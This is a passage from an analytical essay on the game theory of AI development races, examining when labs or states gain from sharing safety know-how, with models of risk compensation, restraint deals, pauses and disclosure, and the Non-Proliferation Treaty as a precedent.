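How much the leader gains also depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) represent this with a parameter called enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that enmity compares how bad a disaster and a rival's victory would be. At the highest level, a firm considers the two equally bad, as in the running example, where the loser gets nothing. If the loser received 50, the leader would have more to lose from an accident, and the same method would be worth 6.3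 to it.

These gains depend on the laggard using the method without taking more risks in response, and on the leader being able to pass it on cheaply. If the laggard needs expensive help to use it, every other lab in danger would benefit from that help too, and each might wait for another to pay for it.

### Holding back without sharing

A shared loss can also make firms slow down even if they exchange no know-how. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from the more advanced firm, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. In one equilibrium, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The laggard keeps racing until it catches up with the leader.

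Whether firms behave this way depends on the risk. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and by 2% if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better by keeping pace once that risk exceeds 2% a year. Even then, each might race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low, that either outcome is possible when it is intermediate, and that the only equilibrium when it is high is for both to keep pace.

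In this model, the laggard adds no danger of its own, so the leader would gain nothing by making it safer. A leader has a reason to share safety know-how when a less advanced rival can also cause an accident.

### Trading know-how for restraint

A leader can also attach conditions to sharing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader could share discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to stop racing. The two competitors in the paper are states, though the logic could also apply to firms.

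In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research. A state that pays has a fixed chance of a discovery and a separate chance of causing a failure that hurts both states. Any discovery beyond what the leader already knows might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be. At the end of each period, the state with more knowledge decides how much to share. The recipient runs no risk of failure from shared knowledge, because the leader has already tried it out.

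Ordinary discoveries yield a benefit every period. A state keeps the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of any discovery they share. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gets an extra benefit in every later period and the other suffers a loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both permanently stop cooperating, which in most cases of interest means racing. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

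The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of knowledge without paying for research. Both states also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

### When the gap is too small or too large

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 a period, and the failures it causes lower each side's payoff by 0.25 a period on average. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period. Winning the race adds 1 a period, and losing subtracts 4. Both states value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now.

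With these values, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The figures in the table come from solving the model. A gain is the difference between keeping the deal and breaking it.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | the laggard breaks the deal |
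| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | both keep it |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | the leader breaks it |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of three, the leader will probably win anyway, so it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Each discovery it shares permanently lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

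Surprisingly, the deal also requires a large penalty for losing the race. If the penalty is 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it even at a gap of one, because it no longer fears defeat enough to share its safety know-how in exchange for a certain win. As the penalty grows, the leader becomes willing to share at wider gaps, until these include gaps at which the laggard is willing to stop.

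A large gap is enough to prevent a race when ordinary discoveries bring little benefit. The laggard then does research only to win, so it gives up once its chance of winning is small enough, whether or not the leader shares anything. If ordinary discoveries are worth a little more, a distant laggard would continue research for their sake. The leader may still compensate the laggard for stopping, however far behind it is, if the failures the laggard would cause would do enough damage. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both states race regardless of the gap between them.

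Stafford and Trager prove the result about large gaps, but they derive the conditions for the Goldilocks effect partly from numerical calculations, so the exact range of gaps matters less than the reason for it. Progress in their model comes in whole discoveries, and they suspect that a version with smoother progress might always rule out a deal between states that are almost level.

### Why cash can fail where sharing works

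The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. One large payment works only if someone can enforce the contract, because otherwise the laggard can take the money and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader has less and less reason to keep paying, because the laggard falls further behind while it does no research and receives no discoveries. At the rates in the example, the laggard's chance of winning an open race drops from 24% at a gap of two to about 6% at a gap of six.

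Suppose the laggard would abandon the race once the gap reached ten. The leader could then stop paying without consequence. A laggard that expects this would rather start racing at nine, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing discoveries avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

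Cash can work when discoveries are rare, because the gap then grows so slowly that the laggard can expect payments for a long time. In some of these cases, only a cash deal works. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off.

This reasoning creates a difficulty for trading safety know-how for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's account, the leader shares capability, and the deal holds because the recipient remains a dangerous competitor. A safety method fully separable from capability would help the laggard without keeping it close to the leader, so in exchange for restraint it would work much like cash. Renting out access to a model without revealing how it works would probably have the same weakness. A leader that wants a lasting promise of restraint may therefore have to share some of the knowledge it least wants to give away, perhaps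 with safety methods added.

### When one side cannot check

In the main model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also test the deal with one side's actions hidden. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot openly use what it finds, and a failure would reveal its research. Cheating does not benefit the laggard if transformative AI is likely to be many periods away, or if failures are frequent or very harmful. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and a leader that expects this never agrees to share.

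In the other version, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader promises to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, the laggard cannot tell that from cheating, and the race resumes.

These are demanding tests of the side that cannot see, but neither version hides both sides' actions at once.

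### The nuclear treaty as a precedent

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. In 1958, US intelligence had judged that several of the objectors could develop a nuclear weapon within a decade.

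The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections to check that they were not building any. In return, Article IV commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

This resembles the deal in the model. The nuclear powers had a reason to offer something because other states were close enough to building a weapon to worry them, and most of those states were still far enough from building one to accept the offer. The International Atomic Energy Agency also helps countries prevent reactor accidents and protect nuclear fuel from theft, which reduces dangers that cross borders. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

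The treaty is weaker evidence that the exchange of technology caused this restraint. Stafford and Trager mention that some states also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. They also discuss the historian Dane Swango's objection that the United States did not see the treaty as a promise of help for those who gave up weapons, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside it. They reply that the offer was still essential to persuading other countries to sign. The case also differs from a race, because nuclear weapons already existed and the deal was about who else would get them.

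A more serious objection is that the help may have spread the ability to make weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports a lively debate over whether the system built around the agency has done more harm than good, in which critics blame the policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that states that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons and to get them. Some of these states may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, so the assistance may not explain the whole pattern. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some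 states to do so.

Civil nuclear technology has low separability, since the same knowledge helps with reactors and with bombs. This made it valuable enough to trade for restraint but also dangerous to share. The treaty had inspectors to limit that danger. Without a comparable safeguard, a deal to share AI capabilities would be more like the assistance that critics object to than like the treaty.

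### Making a pause last longer

Fully separable safety know-how cannot keep a laggard close to the leader, but it can make an agreement more attractive to both sides. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause AI development. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a laggard that secretly restarted could catch up with the paused leader sooner the longer the pause had lasted. It would need 12 months at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. The leader would then have less time to respond, so the countries would need more monitoring to deter cheating.

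The agreement can last as long as that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the agreement, which in Gan's example is until month 18.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and both can check that it does, the chance of a catastrophe during a three-year pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan assumes that governments expect a larger risk under the agreement, 10%. Cutting that risk by the same proportion makes the pause worth more to both countries and cheating less tempting, so the agreement can last until month 25.5.

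Safety know-how is fully separable from capability research in this model too, so sharing it would not help the follower catch up any sooner. A leader might therefore share it to help the follower meet its obligation, which would lengthen the agreement without weakening the leader's position. If some of that know-how also sped up capability research, the leader would have less time to respond to cheating, and the extra months of agreement could disappear.

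The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Checking a safety programme also adds to the cost of monitoring, but the benefit remains as long as the increase is less than 27%.

### If every lab published everything

Sharing one finished stage can intensify a race, but sharing everything might slow it down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds this slowdown for three labs in the limiting case where they publish every capability finding at once.

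Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. If every finding is public, only the average share, z, matters. It determines both T(z), the time until the labs finish, and H(z), the total hazard along the way. The expected payoff of each lab is

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + W/3)

where B is the part of its business that does not depend on winning. The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, and the second is the cost of waiting. Each lab has a one in three chance of the prize, however hard it works.

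If one lab slows down a little, the whole industry finishes later and the total hazard falls. That lab is fully affected by both changes, so it accepts another month of delay whenever that month cuts the total hazard by more than the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The three labs would choose this same pace if they decided together.

Labs that keep their findings private need a much larger cut in hazard to justify waiting. In Gan's calibration, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab controls only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own delay removes less danger. The remaining 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize to a faster rival.

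| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| labs race with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| findings are private, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| every lab publishes every finding at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the first row are inputs, which Gan took or assumed from a published scenario. The model's own results, the 69 months and the 6%, are sensitive to those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, labs that coordinate use 0.72% of their computing power for capability research, twelve times as much as at 75%.

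Gan's model has serious limits. He expects delays and private research in practice, and these would bring back part of the race. At his settings, a lab three months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 39% chance of the prize, rather than the 33% it would have with no lead. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Each lab picks one research share for the whole period and cannot change its safety effort. Its payoff excludes income from customers during the race and any harm to people outside the industry.

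The labs in the model also start at the same level. A lab with a lead would lose it by publishing, so it would have good reason to refuse. The result therefore describes a rule that every lab follows and does not show that any lab would start publishing on its own. The result also depends on the labs sharing capability findings. If they published only safety findings, each could still win the prize by being faster, so the main reason to race would remain.

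### Openness in science

Scientists compete to be first too, yet many believe in sharing what they find. In a survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists by Louis and colleagues (2001), 91% agreed that scientists should share all their relevant data, though the survey measured their beliefs rather than their behavior. Two philosophers of science, Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen, have modelled why people who want credit for themselves might support a norm of sharing.

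In Strevens's model, research groups race towards a discovery, and exchanging information makes each group more likely to reach it. If the exchange helps them all in the same proportion, it does not change who is likely to win when more than one would eventually succeed, so everyone gains from an agreement to share. Likewise, in the running example, if an exchange doubles both firms' speed in every stage, the leader's chance of winning stays at three in four, while the value of its position rises from 59.5 to 66.8 and the laggard's from 14.05 to 19.2. If only the laggard's first stage speeds up, the leader's chance falls to two in three, and the leader would prefer secrecy.

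In Heesen's model, research has several stages, and a scientist can publish after each one. Publishing earns credit for that stage and for any earlier ones that nobody has published. Waiting improves the chance of finishing the next stage first, but a rival may publish in the meantime and take the credit. Heesen finds that scientists will publish as they go if early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones.

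Suppose two equally fast scientists are competing on two equally hard stages worth 100 units of credit in total. One has finished the first stage, and the other will publish as soon as they finish it too. If each stage earns 50 units, the leader can expect 75 from publishing now and 62.5 from waiting. If the first stage earns 10 and the second 90, the leader can expect 55 from publishing and 72.5 from waiting. In this example, publishing is better whenever the first stage earns more than a third of the credit.

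AI labs' capability research probably doesn't meet Heesen's condition, because most of the money comes from the last stages, when a lab can sell a working system. If so, his model gives no reason to expect labs to publish earlier results by default. Strevens's model is more encouraging for safety. If a safety method makes no lab faster, sharing it leaves every lab's chance of winning unchanged, and each lab that would be harmed by accidents gains when the others use it. Labs could therefore benefit from a norm of sharing all safety-relevant results while keeping their capability research private.

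Such a norm would not be self-enforcing, since labs could freeload on it as they could on a direct exchange. A lab would also be tempted to hold back any safety result that might help a rival move faster. Public commitments might help, because a lab that broke one would damage its reputation.

Limiting the norm to safety creates a further problem. Strevens argues that scientists settle on sharing everything partly because the rule is simple, and that a more selective agreement would be harder to run. A safety norm is selective, so someone has to decide which results count as safety-relevant. The lab that knows most about a result also has a commercial reason to classify it as something else.

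## Whether safer rivals take more risks

A leader gains less from sharing a safety method if the laggard responds by taking more risks. In the earlier example, a free method that cut the laggard's accident rate from 0.1 a year to 0.02 was worth 5.0 to the leader. If the laggard becomes less careful and its accident rate settles at 0.06, the leader gains only 2.4. The leader gains nothing if the laggard also shortens its first stage from 24 months to about 17.

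In the best-known example of risk compensation, Peltzman (1975) found that drivers offset much of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on Risk Compensation* points out that AI labs might do the same. Training on human feedback makes a model more reliable, so a lab may feel comfortable releasing a more capable and possibly more dangerous model.

### Dividing effort between safety and performance

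Suppose a lab puts a share z of its effort into performance and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning a prize W of 100 is z, and it already has a business worth B. An accident would destroy both. The chance of avoiding one is

e^(−z/[θ(1 − z)])

where θ measures how much safety each unit of safety effort buys. Safety know-how raises θ. The lab chooses z to maximise (B + zW) multiplied by this chance. At the best z, a little more performance effort raises the first factor by the same proportion as it lowers the second:

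W/(B + zW) = 1/[θ(1 − z)²], or θ(1 − z)² = z + B/W

If θ is no higher than B/W, the lab stays out of the race.

| θ | Effort on performance if B = 50 | Chance of an accident if B = 50 | Effort on performance if B = 0 | Chance of an accident if B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 27% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 18% | 19.4% | 38% | 46.1% |
| 2 | 35% | 23.5% | 50% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 22.1% | 61% | 32.3% |
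| 8 | 63% | 18.8% | 70% | 25.7% |

For a lab with nothing to lose, better safety methods always lower the risk, but the lab offsets part of the reduction by shifting effort to performance. When θ doubles from 1 to 2, the chance of an accident falls from 46% to 39%. It would fall to 27% if the lab divided its effort as before.

The lab with a business to protect is safer in every row. At first it stays out of the race because of the danger, but better safety methods lead it to join. Once it is racing with θ at 1, its methods have to become about seven times as effective before the risk falls below its starting level. Sharing know-how is therefore most likely to backfire with a cautious rival.

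The exact figures depend on the formula for accidents, which the model adapts from *Notes on Risk Compensation*. In that paper, a lab can push capability as far as it likes, and a lab with nothing to lose runs a 63% risk of an accident no matter how good its safety methods are.

Compensation stops when a lab can't go any faster. Suppose a chip shortage means that no more than half the lab's effort can usefully go into performance. The lab with no business reaches that limit when θ is 2. The next doubling of θ then cuts its risk from 39% to 22%, rather than to the 32% it would reach without the limit.

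Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, study the same trade-off among competing developers. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can wipe out all the benefit of a safety breakthrough, and that total safety rises only once safety is cheap enough for firms to reach the limit of performance. The group considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because in their model it requires a particular rule for who wins and an improvement that helps at every level of performance. In the table above, risk shows a net increase without any special rule, but only for a lab that was holding back.

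### When only the winner's safety counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its technology works without a disaster. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

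Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the laggard's, and the loser gets a quarter of what the winner gets. If the leader chooses safety q, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below q − 0.2. The laggard gains from doing so if q − 0.2 is more than 0.25q, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below 0.27 to avoid being overtaken. At a safety level of 0.27, the chance of a disaster is 73%.

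Now extend the model so that a new method halves what safety costs in score.

| Who has the method | Winner's safety | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| neither team | 0.27 | 73% |
| the leader only | 0.80 | 20% |
| both teams | 0.53 | 47% |

The leader does best by keeping the method to itself. If it shares, the laggard can overtake while still being fairly safe. That makes overtaking more attractive, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Both teams are still safer than if the method did not exist, unless they are exactly level, in which case they cut safety to zero no matter how little they would give up to be safe.

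Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that these results rest on the unrealistic assumptions that the more capable team is certain to win and that only the winner can cause an accident. When luck matters enough, a small edge isn't worth the extra danger, and the race is perfectly safe. They note that leading labs still invest a good deal in safety, contrary to the original model's prediction. If the loser can also cause an accident, it has more reason to be careful, but each team gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The second effect is stronger, so the total risk rises. They suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader in such cases, the reverse of the gifts considered so far.

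Competition between AI labs can affect safety differently from competition between their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition generally raises spending on safety, but the competitors are businesses that pay for access to a model. They bear costs if the model is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. This gives a lab a reason to invest in safety but doesn't remove the pressure to finish before another lab.

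### Less danger or faster safety research

Safety know-how can make it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research, or it can help safety research keep up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, these two benefits have opposite effects on restraint.

In the earlier example of firms that keep pace with safety research, the firms can hold back only if racing carries at least a 2% risk of disaster a year. A method that cuts the risk from 2.5% to 1.5% therefore leads them to race, and the chance of a disaster over ten years rises from zero to 14%. If know-how instead lets safety research advance at three-quarters of racing speed, rather than half, the threshold drops to 1%, and the firms can hold back even at a risk of 1.5%.

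### When a laggard cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about states, adds the option of waiting. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a less powerful version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe and certain to work.

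A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount that depends on enmity. In the paper's first example, that amount is 0.3 and the milder version causes a disaster 5% of the time. In the next table, one state starts a level ahead. The last column comes from solving the model with the paper's values and, as in the paper, using the safest equilibrium when there are several.

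| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | both wait, and use the milder version if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 18% | the leader uses the milder version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful if level | 9.4% |
| 16% | both always use their most powerful version | 17.1% |
| 10% | both always use their most powerful version | 10.7% |
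| 6% | both always use their most powerful version | 6.4% |

Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Even if that risk is cut to 6%, a disaster is still more likely than it was at 22%.

The same help can make a disaster less likely between bitter rivals. If the penalty for losing is 0.6, the states use their most powerful version even when its risk is 25%. Cutting that risk to 18% then lowers the chance of a disaster from 27% to 19%. Between the milder rivals, the same cut would raise the chance from 3.7% to 9.4%.

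Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer. In this example, cutting the less powerful version's risk from 5% to 1% while the most powerful version's risk stays at 22% lowers the chance of a disaster from 3.7% to 1.6%, because neither state switches to the more dangerous version.

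A laggard takes more safety risks when losing would be very bad for it and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. In another example, a laggard that uses its best version runs an 11% risk of disaster, but once it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk. Helping such a laggard catch up can therefore make the race safer, although help can also make a laggard that was too far behind to try just capable enough to take the risk.

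These results also hold with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But each state learns at a fixed speed, and its chance of winning with a given version is the same whatever its rival knows. A firm that could speed up its research might do so rather than gamble on an unsafe product.

### Evidence from an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han provide some evidence on how people respond when a race becomes less dangerous. They recruited 471 people online, of whom about 70% finished. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The winner received another 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk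 of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round | Risk to a winner who chose Unsafe that often |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Players chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10% than when it was 60%, but this offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk. The comparison is imperfect because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing earlier results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for such characteristics.

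The effect of falling behind was modest and appeared only in some situations. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. If a level player chose Unsafe 58% of the time, the average for all players, a player one step behind would choose it about 65% of the time and a player one step ahead about 51%. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is too strong given this reversal and the weak statistical support for the main effect.

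The experiment can show that competition leads some people to take avoidable risks, but it provides little evidence of how much a firm would do so. The players risked only a few pounds, could not harm each other through an accident, and received no know-how from a rival. A lab's managers have far more at stake and more time to calculate, which could make them respond more strongly to a change in risk.

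### Which techniques also raise capability

Risk compensation depends on how the recipient responds, whereas know-how with low separability, which is hard to share without also sharing capabilities, makes the recipient more capable however it responds. Training with human feedback has both problems, but basic versions of the method are already public, so the remaining question is whether to share refinements. A refinement that makes a model more helpful is much more valuable to a rival in the race than one that only improves how the model refuses dangerous requests.

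Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A lab could use it to check a model for deception, but also to find out why the model fails at a task and fix the fault. A general tool for studying models is therefore harder to separate from capability than a finding about one dangerous behaviour. Such a tool probably adds little to capability as long as further training is an easier way to improve a model than examining its parts.

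A misuse classifier is a separate system that screens a model's requests and answers and blocks content such as help with making a weapon. Sharing one adds nothing to what the rival's model can do, so separability is high. But sharing it could still cause a good deal of risk compensation, because the classifier may allow the rival to sell a model that it had held back for fear of misuse, and the income could pay for more research.

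Some gains in capability can even make a rival more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient Tradeoffs and the Safety-Usefulness Tradeoff Model* argues that capability research can increase what a reasonable developer spends on safety. Similarly, in the model of divided effort, if a lab with nothing to lose gained a business worth 50 from the know-how, its chance of an accident would fall from 46% to 19% when θ is 1. But the lab would also be a stronger competitor, so the leader might still prefer not to help.

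### Safety know-how that makes a lab more cautious

Tests for dangerous behaviour measure how dangerous a model is without making it safer to use, so they don't directly encourage a lab to go faster. Suppose the lab with a business worth 50 believes θ is 4 when it is really 1. It puts half its effort into performance and runs a 63% risk of an accident. A test that reveals the truth leads it to slow down, and the risk drops to 19%. Good news has the opposite effect. If the lab believes θ is 1 when it is really 4, learning the truth raises its risk from 5% to 22%. Sharing tests is therefore most useful when rivals are overconfident.

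A reader's reply to *Notes on Risk Compensation* makes a similar case for much technical safety research, because such research helps developers agree on how large the risks are. The reply also doubts that labs are holding back much now. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety know-how can't make them go faster, and sharing it only lowers the risk. The post's author largely agrees about the present but expects restraint to grow as AI becomes more dangerous. This may have begun. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that leaders of other AI firms supported him. If labs slow down, they will have more room to speed up again when someone gives them a better safety method.

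Safety know-how is most likely to make a reckless lab safer, because that lab has the least room to speed up in response. But a reckless lab may also be the least likely to use the know-how. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P Doom*, a forum post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that financial pressure may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. A leader may have to make a safety method cheap and easy to use to get such a rival to adopt it, and the rival would most readily adopt a method that also improved its product.

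## What disclosure tells rivals about position and danger

A safety publication can change what a rival does even if the rival never uses the method, because it may also show how capable the publisher's models are. A lab that reports an alarming test result gives its rivals a reason to slow down, but they may suspect that the lab reported it to slow them down.

### Close rivals and distant ones

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a state's performance is its capability minus the safety level it chooses. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus enmity, unless a disaster leaves both with nothing.

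The better performer does not always win. A state whose performance is x higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−dx))

where d is decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance counts compared with luck. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if d is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and its scientists had begun to conceal their results. It then spent far more on speeding up the work.

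Openness has two opposing effects, which are easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9. A state that knows only its own capability sets its safety at that capability divided by 1.9. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at the gap between them divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1.

| Stronger state's capability | Weaker state's capability | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
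|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 37% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 37% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 68% | 44% |

Rivals that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead, while those that learn they are far apart race less hard, because the leader is secure and the laggard has little hope of overtaking.

Decisiveness determines which effect is larger on average. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical case, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. Public information is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Solving the model at a decisiveness of 20 gives an average risk of about 55% with public capabilities and less than 50% with private ones. At lower decisiveness, luck matters more, and even rivals with equal capabilities gain little by cutting corners. If their capabilities are public, their risk of disaster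 is 89% at a decisiveness of 20, 63% at 6 and 26% at 3.

States that do not know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that do. In the extreme case with the same numbers, the risk is only 20%, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would change the result. AI labs can't realistically remain ignorant in this way, because they can test their own models.

The results suggest that a lab should worry less about revealing its position early in a race, or when it has a large lead. Late in a close race, it could publish a safety method without the results that show how capable its model is, but rivals would then find it harder to judge whether the method works.

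Two Cold War cases show how claims and demonstrations can differ. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, the same month as the boast, was a real demonstration by a close rival. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

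Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the build-up. Their model fits Sputnik well but fits the missile case less neatly, because the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and in the model a state that is sure its rival is far ahead relaxes.

The model also fixes in advance what each state knows, but a lab can choose what to reveal. If only labs with large leads disclosed their position, rivals would take silence as a sign that the race was close.

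### Holding a safe pace when progress is hidden

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, so neither can react to the other. In a longer race, openness also lets a firm check that its rival is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh study this in an extension of their model where a firm deploys each new capability after a fixed lag. Until then, its rival cannot see the capability, and the capability does not affect profits or risk. In the equilibrium that sustains restraint at intermediate risk, both firms keep to the safe pace until one sees that the other has departed from it, and then both race forever.

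Suppose a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one that races. If one firm secretly races for a year while its rival does safety research, it will be ahead by half a year's worth of racing when the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but no faster, so it never closes the gap.

In the earlier example, profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if both keep pace. The next table adds a discount rate of 10% and the assumption that a firm's profit rises by 8% a year when the firm itself progresses at full speed and falls by 4% a year when its rival does.

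| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest lag at which the firms can keep a safe pace |
|---|---|
| below 2% | none |
| 2.1% | 0.6 years |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8.2 years |
| 4% or more | any lag |

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The lags in the table are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, and firms facing a 25% risk could tolerate only about four months of secrecy.

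Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Firms could use an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) that tracks research inside the lab. This would make restraint possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag before rivals learn of each other's progress.

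Delay in learning what a rival has done also makes it harder for firms to stop altogether. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop for good, but its rival finds out only later. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped gives up profit while still exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

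Detecting somewhat faster whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse. Suppose each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, but fears that the rival may be a type that never stops. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops early. When detection becomes faster still, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again.

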